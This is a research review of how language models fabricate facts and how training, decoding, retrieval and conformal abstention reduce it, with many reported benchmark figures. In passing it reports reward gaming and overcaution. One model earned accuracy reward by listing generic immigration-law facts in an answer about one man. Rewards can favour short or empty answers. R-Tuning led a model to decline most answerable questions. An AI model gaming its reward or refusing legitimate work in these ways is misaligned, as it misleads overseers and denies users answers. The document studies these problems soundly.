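Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, address that problem by sorting wrong answers by how the model arrived at them. They gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association with the name. "Chicago" would be such an error, because Obama has strong links to the city. If blocking the name made less difference, they classed the error as unassociated, which in practice means a guess.

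For Llama, the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers were:

| Signal | Guesses | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal states | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes detect whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the person. The model is usually right when it does this, but it also does this when it recalls the wrong thing. The same difference appeared in training, where Llama learned to decline 82% of new guesses but only 33% of new errors driven by association.

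Guesses made up 84% of Llama's errors in this sample, which is encouraging, but the share depends on the subject. Among the people and things with the most Wikipedia readers, about 29% of errors were association-driven. Users probably ask more often about familiar subjects, so the errors they see may be harder to detect than those in a test full of obscure names.

A falsehood that the training text repeats as fact should be at least as hard to detect, since the model learns it the same way it learns a truth. Some popular misconceptions may be an exception, because the training text also contains corrections. Aiersilan's probes did well on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions, although they had been trained on other questions from the same test. If the text contains only the false version, a model that abstained whenever it would otherwise guess could still state the falsehood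 with full confidence. Finding the error would require a source outside the model.

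## Whether training can teach a model to stop fabricating

Post-training might teach language models to use their internal signs of uncertainty when deciding whether to answer. Researchers have tried giving models examples of "I don't know", training them to prefer more factual answers, and changing the rewards in reinforcement learning. These methods usually reduce wrong answers on the kind of question used in training. They differ in how many right answers they also prevent and how well the new behaviour carries over to other subjects.

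### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, describe a version of an earlier technique called R-Tuning:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with random sampling.
2. If all 256 answers are wrong, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
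3. Fine-tune the model on the edited data.

If the model gets a question right only once in 256 tries, the training data still include the real answer, so the model is trained to answer some questions it will almost always get wrong.

The larger problem is that the model learns to decline too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in training, right answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3% because the model declined 87.8% of the questions.

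Wei, Yang and colleagues saw the same thing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their Llama model solved 83.0% of the problems before fine-tuning, but declined to answer 91.3% of them after R-Tuning on factual questions. Fine-tuning itself may have caused part of this damage, since a model fine-tuned on the ordinary answers, with no "I don't know" among them, solved only 16.3%.

### How new facts can damage old ones

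Fine-tuning can also cause hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it under ten different prompts, even with repeated sampling. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

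The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it began to make mistakes about facts outside the training set that it had known before. A simple equation described the pattern well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. The harm was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. The model then got 95.6% of its best-known facts right if training stopped early, but 55.8% if training continued until it had learned every example. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, as does removing the unknown facts.

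The new facts in such training seem to interfere with similar old ones, so that learning that an invented place called "Bergadena" is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, like Bergadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while codes lowered it by at most 4. One common explanation was that such training teaches a habit of guessing, but that habit should develop equally with names and codes.

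The interference is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions when their output probabilities differed from the copy's. In an experiment with real facts, this reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. However, they measured only facts the model had known beforehand, so fine-tuning could still teach a model to guess when it never knew the answer.

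### Training on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, a 2023 paper, applied this to factual accuracy with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). To build the pairs, *FLAME* (2024) had a model write ten biographies of each person, scored each one by the share of its claims that a reference source supported, and compared all 45 possible pairs. DPO then adjusts the model to reduce

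loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(better)/π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63. The model gets information only about which whole answer was better, not about which claims were false.

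Shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors, so a model can learn to write less instead of writing more accurately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore discarded pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 10%. Raters also sometimes prefer the less factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct these preferences.

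The gains from DPO have been modest. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, report that DPO lowered the share of false claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B from 76.2% to 66.9%. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that nearly all preference methods did poorly on material unlike their training data.

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers during training and a program scores each one, which gives the model more opportunity to exploit the scoring. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for accuracy and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

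They responded with a reward that has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web searches support. B is 1 if another model rates the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. Across six tests, this training reduced the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims by 23%.

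Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, and the number of correct claims hardly changed. However, the reward doesn't penalize a false claim if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it. An empty answer also gets a 1, and the main safeguard against empty answers is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

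### Rewards for right answers alone

Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and calculates an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

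Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Under a binary reward, "I don't know" never scores above the average, so the model gradually stops saying it.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using competition problems they had made unsolvable. In one, a set of consecutive whole numbers is on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. Without that detail the problem has no unique answer, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

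After standard training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 2% of unsolvable problems. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training data with unsolvable problems and rewarded the model for declining them, this rose to 90%. The model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after standard training. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of American competition problems, but stayed at 72% on another set. The tests did not include answerable factual questions, so the model might have reached 99% partly by declining factual questions in general.

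Reasoning models also do worse on long factual answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found hallucination rates 10 points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B. They suspect the focus on mathematics and programming is responsible but did not test this.

### Three-way rewards

A developer can give abstaining a higher reward than answering wrongly. Wei, Yang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If GRPO samples one abstention and three wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. But if more than half of the sampled answers are right, abstaining scores below the average, and training discourages it.

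Training Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, reduced its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3% when it had no retrieved documents. Right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%, and abstentions rose from about 15% to 45%. With retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

The reward for abstaining, a, sets how cautious the model should be: answering pays only above a confidence of (1 + a)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values on the questions with retrieved documents:

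| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 75% cut wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of trade-off across several models and datasets.

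Gao and colleagues found that three-way rewards can also train a model to abstain every time. Early in training, most of the groups from which the model learns about abstention contain only abstentions and errors. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention in the example above would have an advantage of 1.73 even if its reward were −0.9, barely better than an error's. The model therefore abstains more and more. If it comes to abstain every time, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning, which happened in one of their runs.

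Their alternative, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group. If any sampled answer is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as an error. If none is right, an abstention scores 1. For the first stage of training, half of the data uses a binary reward, so that the model improves its recall before it learns when to abstain. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
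|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 6.4 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL gives more right answers than the untrained model. But the binary reward raised the same model's right answers to 56.3%, so abstention appears to lower accuracy by about 14 points. KARL's rate of wrong answers is also 27 points lower than with the binary reward.

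KARL also encourages some poor guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be right, in which case KARL penalises abstaining. The best method depends on the model and on how much an error matters. For Qwen2.5-7B, KARL gave 26.3% right answers and 24.2% wrong ones, for a net score (right minus wrong) of 2.1. The ordinary three-way reward gave fewer right answers (11.9%) but also far fewer wrong ones (5.1%), for a net score of 6.8.

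### A reward for honest confidence

A three-way reward forces the model to choose between answering and abstaining. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to answer and state its confidence, q. The reward is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between q and the outcome. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

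If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never positive and is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

For a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

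| Response | Binary | Three-way | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and states 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Answers and states 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Says "I don't know" (with 0% confidence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The binary reward favours answering, whatever confidence the model states, and the three-way reward favours abstaining. With the Brier penalty, the model does best to answer and state 30% confidence.

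Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, whereas its honest best answer would lose 0.21 on average. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, has a similar flaw even when combined with the reward for being right. The honest answer would then earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, and the absurd one would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

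Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
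| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The model still answered 38% of the questions wrongly, but it stated more suitable confidence in those answers. That helps only if the reader sees the stated confidence or a program withholds answers below some threshold. The stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.69, so such a threshold would still withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through.

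Later work has extended this method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning.

### Training the model or training a filter

In October 2026 Terven and colleagues also compared their trained judge, which filters the answers of an unchanged Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning on the same model. They told the model the confidence threshold, t, and gave it a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

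Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the untrained model answered 79.4% of trivia questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. The best of four reinforcement learning variants answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong. The judge did better on both counts, letting through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong.

The judge also responded much more to the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell from about 41% to 21% with the judge, but by only 2 percentage points with the best reinforcement learning variant. One likely reason is that when every response in a group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards by the same amount. Comparing each reward with the group average cancels out this shift, so the model learns about the threshold only from groups that include an abstention.

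The comparison does not show that filters are always better. Reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the judge, and its results varied a lot between runs. Wei, Yang and colleagues got much larger gains from a different training set-up.

### Transfer and lost answers

Training a model on one subject often reduces its errors on another, but the effect on right answers is hard to predict. After Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model on CRAG, it gave 30.9% wrong answers on Natural Questions instead of 49.2%, with almost no loss of right ones. When Gao and colleagues trained the same model on Natural Questions with the same three-way reward, wrong answers to biomedical questions fell from 43.9% to 4.0%, but right answers also fell, from 55.8% to 39.0%. KARL kept right answers to the biomedical questions at 57.7%, with 9.5% wrong.

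Improvements in calibration also transfer unevenly. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 to 16 points on factual questions like those in the training data. The gap stayed at about 33 points on school mathematics, although the model's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

Comparing totals before and after training can miss lost answers, because a model may learn to answer some questions while declining others it used to get right. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the model guess after each abstention, which shows how many right answers it withheld. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a similar check on their trained models and found that accuracy held up when the models had to guess. The training had apparently made the models abstain more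 often but removed little of their knowledge.

Grading errors can also teach a model to decline questions it can answer, because training penalises the model for each correct answer that is marked wrong. Terven and colleagues used a program that marked an answer as right only if it matched a listed wording. A reviewer, with help from ChatGPT, checked 62 responses that the program marked as wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample was not random, so the overall error rate is unknown.

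## What decoding, retrieval and checking change when the answer is produced

Developers can also reduce fabrication without retraining the model, by changing how the program picks each word, giving the model documents to answer from, or checking the answer before the user sees it.

### Changing how the program picks words

Setting the temperature to zero, or greedy decoding, prevents errors that come from sampling a less probable answer when the most probable one is right. If a model gives the right year a probability of 60%, sampling produces a wrong year 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. But greedy decoding does not help when the most probable answer is wrong, as it often is for an obscure person's birthday. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination rates hardly changed with temperature in *HalluHard*, a test of long answers with citations. A temperature of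 zero also makes semantic entropy useless as a warning sign, because every sampled answer is the same.

*DoLa* (2023) introduced a decoding method that compares layers of the network. The program normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, but it can do the same with an earlier layer. The method assumes that factual knowledge emerges mostly in the later layers, so it favours tokens whose probability rises on the way up:

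score = ln(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington State, and the model is choosing between two tokens:

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 80% | 55% | 0.69 | 23% |
| Olympia | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 77% |

DoLa gives the right answer, "Olympia", where greedy decoding would give "Seattle". At each step, DoLa compares the last layer with the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from it. It also drops any token with less than a tenth of the leading token's final probability. Otherwise, a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in ten million in the earlier layer to one in ten thousand in the last would have a ratio of 1,000 and be chosen.

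DoLa raised the scores of Meta's early LLaMA models on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points. But it can only amplify what the network has learned, so it can't help if no layer favours an obscure person's real birthday. If the later layers favour a learned falsehood, DoLa makes that falsehood more likely too.

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compares two runs of the model, one with a supplied document and one without:

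score = (1 + α) × ln(probability with document) − α × ln(probability without it)

Suppose a document says that a company has moved from Leeds to York. Without the document, the model gives Leeds 90% and York 10%. With it, the model still gives Leeds 60% and York 40%, because what it learned in training favours Leeds. If α is 1, the scores are 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for Leeds and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for York, so York gets 80% after rescaling. The method helps when the document is right, but if the document is out of date, it makes the model more likely to repeat the document's error.

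Developers can also steer the model's hidden state directly. They record the hidden state as the model processes true and false statements, find a direction that separates the two, and push the state in that direction as the model writes. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this method to raise a small model's TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%, but found that pushing harder made the answers less helpful. Directions learned from one kind of question may fail on another, as probes often do.

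### Asking the model to hold back or check itself

A prompt can state a reward for abstaining. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence score, and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. The prompt also listed principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

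The researchers tested this on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. For GPT-5 mini, their percentages work out roughly as follows per 1,000 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 453 | 517 | 30 | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 | 53% |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 19% |
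| Cut-off on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 436 | 18% |

The last column comes from making the model guess after each abstention. I-CALM prevented most of the wrong answers and kept about four-fifths of the right ones, but only about 65% of the answers it let through were right, below the 70% that the payoffs require. A program that discarded the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM on this model, but worse on the other two, a small Gemini and Llama 3 8B. The plain instruction to admit uncertainty was useless for Llama, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

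Chain-of-verification makes the model check its own draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) describe four steps in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions, ideally without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

A model asked to list politicians born in New York may include Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the same model may correctly say Chicago, and it can then remove her from the list. If the list were still in its context when it answered the second question, the model might copy the mistake.

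On questions that asked for lists, this method cut the average number of wrong items in a Llama model's answers from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right items by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats when asked about it separately.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate, a separate program that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate calculates a "support deficit":

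S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- P is how closely the answer matches the model's answer to a rephrased question.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that can be traced to the supplied text.

If S is above 0.55, the system abstains. Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions, only ten of which had a text that clearly answered them. The other 40 had missing, irrelevant or contradictory evidence, or came with pressure to answer confidently. The hallucination rate here is the share of all 50 questions on which the model answered when it should have abstained or, in one case, answered wrongly.

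| Model | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

When two sources contradicted each other, the gate let through unsupported answers from GPT-4o on seven of the ten questions. The model kept drawing on just one of the sources, so its answers were consistent and used words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

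The instruction caught these cases, but it also made GPT-4o refuse one of the ten answerable questions, and the combined design kept that refusal. The resulting 10% rate of wrongly refusing answerable questions is rough because it rests on a single question. The benefit of adding the gate is equally uncertain, because it prevented one additional error by GPT-3.5 Turbo and none by GPT-4o. The combined design with GPT-4o scored 98%, while a program that refused every question would have scored 80%, because 40 of the 50 questions should have been refused.

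In a second test, with 100 questions and no documents, the gate raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstentions from 62% to 100%. But Hintsanen counted every answer in that test as a hallucination, even if it was true. Such a gate would block a lot of correct answers from an assistant that often has to answer from memory.

### What retrieval adds, and where it goes wrong

Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned, which self-checking cannot do. A program searches the web or a database, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model answer from them.

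Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of Mary Hall, a teacher whose obituary appeared in a local newspaper. The model's search may return the obituary of a different Mary Hall. If the search finds the right obituary, the model may misread it and give the date of her death. Or the model may invent a birthday and cite the obituary, which mentions only her age. The last error is the hardest for a reader to notice, because the link works and leads to an article about the right person.

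Finding the right document is especially hard in law, because a case can match the wording of a question but come from another jurisdiction or have been overruled. In *Hallucination-Free?*, an early study led by Stanford researchers, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search large legal databases. Companies in the field had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucination. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, counting both false statements and claims that the cited source did not support. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often.

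A model can also make errors when given the right text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), models given relevant documents still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents.

Search works much better on subjects that the web covers well. On FActScore, which checks the claims in biographies, seven models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier had average hallucination rates between 3.7% and 37.7% without web access (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). Five of those models had rates between 1.0% and 5.7% with web access (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

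### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming requires citations for factual claims.

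Another program grades these answers by taking five claims from each and searching for the cited sources. It reads full texts, including PDFs, because search snippets often omit the relevant passage. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In one case, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper and said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

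These rates are for the two models tested both with and without search. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
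| With search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. The programming figures are the share of whole responses with at least one invented package, function or installation command, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

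On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' inability to open PDFs from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT-5.2 Thinking cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between the two models.

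A rate of 30% may include claims that are true but cited to the wrong source, so the share of false claims may be lower. The wrong citation still leaves the reader without support for those claims. The grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references but 88% of content judgements. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements.

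Earlier errors affected later answers. In subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because follow-up questions narrowed the task to a particular function or bug.

Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions without search was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

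Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. An obscure item may have appeared in the training data just enough to make the model guess. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore skip the search where it is most needed.

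### Fitting a threshold with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal abstention lets a developer know in advance, under certain conditions, how many errors will remain. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, using the similarity between a model's sampled answers to measure confidence. The developer fits the confidence threshold for answering on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the system.

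With n held-out questions and a target error rate of α, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which, there and at every higher setting,

(wrong answers let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the system gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α, averaged over possible sets of held-out questions. Suppose a developer has 99 held-out questions, a target of 5%, and four settings to choose from:

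| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | (Wrong + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 72 | 27 | 28% |
| 60% | 75 | 62 | 13 | 14% |
| 80% | 50 | 46 | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 30 | 29 | 1 | 2% |

The developer chooses 80%. The system then answers about half of the questions and withholds 26 of the 72 right answers it could have given.

This works because the user's next question can be treated as the hundredth. If all 100 questions come from the same source in random order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. A threshold that lets through at most five wrong answers on the full hundred therefore has at most a 5% chance of letting one through on the new question. The developer does not yet know whether the model will get that question wrong, so the formula adds 1 to cover the worst case, which can only make the threshold stricter.

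The bound applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the example, 4 of the 50 answers given are wrong, or 8%, although the target was 5%. A user who sees only the answers could easily misunderstand the bound.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but a poor measure forces a higher threshold and more abstention. If a model is completely confident in its wrong answers to 6% of questions, only a threshold that refuses every question can be expected to meet a 5% target. Strict targets also need more data. With fewer than 99 held-out questions, the formula cannot give a 1% bound even if the system lets through no errors.

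The guarantee fails when users' questions differ in kind from the held-out ones. Suppose 90% of the held-out questions concern familiar subjects and 10% concern obscure court cases. At the chosen threshold, the system wrongly answers 2% of the familiar questions and 32% of the legal ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, which meets the target. If a law firm adopts the system and half its questions concern obscure cases and half concern familiar subjects, the overall rate rises to 17%. The rate on obscure cases is 32% in both settings, because the guarantee covers only the average across subjects.

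A long conversation can break the condition in the same way. If the threshold was fitted on opening questions, the bound does not cover the third turn of a HalluHard conversation, where the model may be building on its own earlier mistake. The bound also depends on accurate grading of the held-out answers, because a grader that accepted unsupported claims would make the threshold too low.

### Combining the controls

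Combining checks helps most when they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their failures were independent, but still 20% if both missed the same errors, such as a falsehood that the model repeats however it is asked. Combining checks can also block more right answers. Two checks that each block 10% of right answers would together block 19% if they blocked answers independently.

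A developer can apply conformal abstention to the output of the whole system, including search and self-checks, without having to guess how the checks interact. Better retrieval lets the system answer more questions within the same error limit. The developer must refit the threshold after changing the model, the search engine or the prompts, since any of these can change how confidence relates to accuracy.

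A long answer is harder to keep free of errors than a short one. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 67% chance of containing no error. The developer can withhold the whole answer or delete its doubtful claims, and the user loses some correct information either way.

In the example with 99 questions, the developer could promise users that the system will give wrong answers to at most 5% of questions from the same mix, and warn them that it will decline about half. The promise would not cover a subject missing from the held-out questions, and nobody could tell a user which answers are wrong.

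## How hallucination rates have changed on tests

Hallucination rates depend on the test as well as the model, so no single trend line shows how much less language models hallucinate than they used to. A rate published for one mix of questions does not carry over to another, and neither does an error limit fitted on one mix.

A model's hallucination rate can change greatly with its instructions. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly in one run and 76.7% when told to guess. Access to search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate on HalluHard. Tests differ even more in their questions. A model summarising a document only needs to stick to the text, while a model answering an obscure question from memory may never have learned the answer. Progress therefore has to be measured by comparing successive models on the same test.

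### AA-Omniscience in its first year

In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues launched a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and people only reviewed and validated them. The models had to answer from memory. Recall matters even when a model can use a search engine, because the model's search terms depend on it. Someone who asks a programming question about "MCP" probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, and a model that interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

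The questions were hard. Only Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, in that order, had net scores (percent right minus percent wrong) above zero, and only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1 came first because of its fairly low hallucination rate of 48%, the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly. Its accuracy must have been about a third, because getting 33% right and 48% of the other 67% wrong gives a net score of about 1. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but guessed more.

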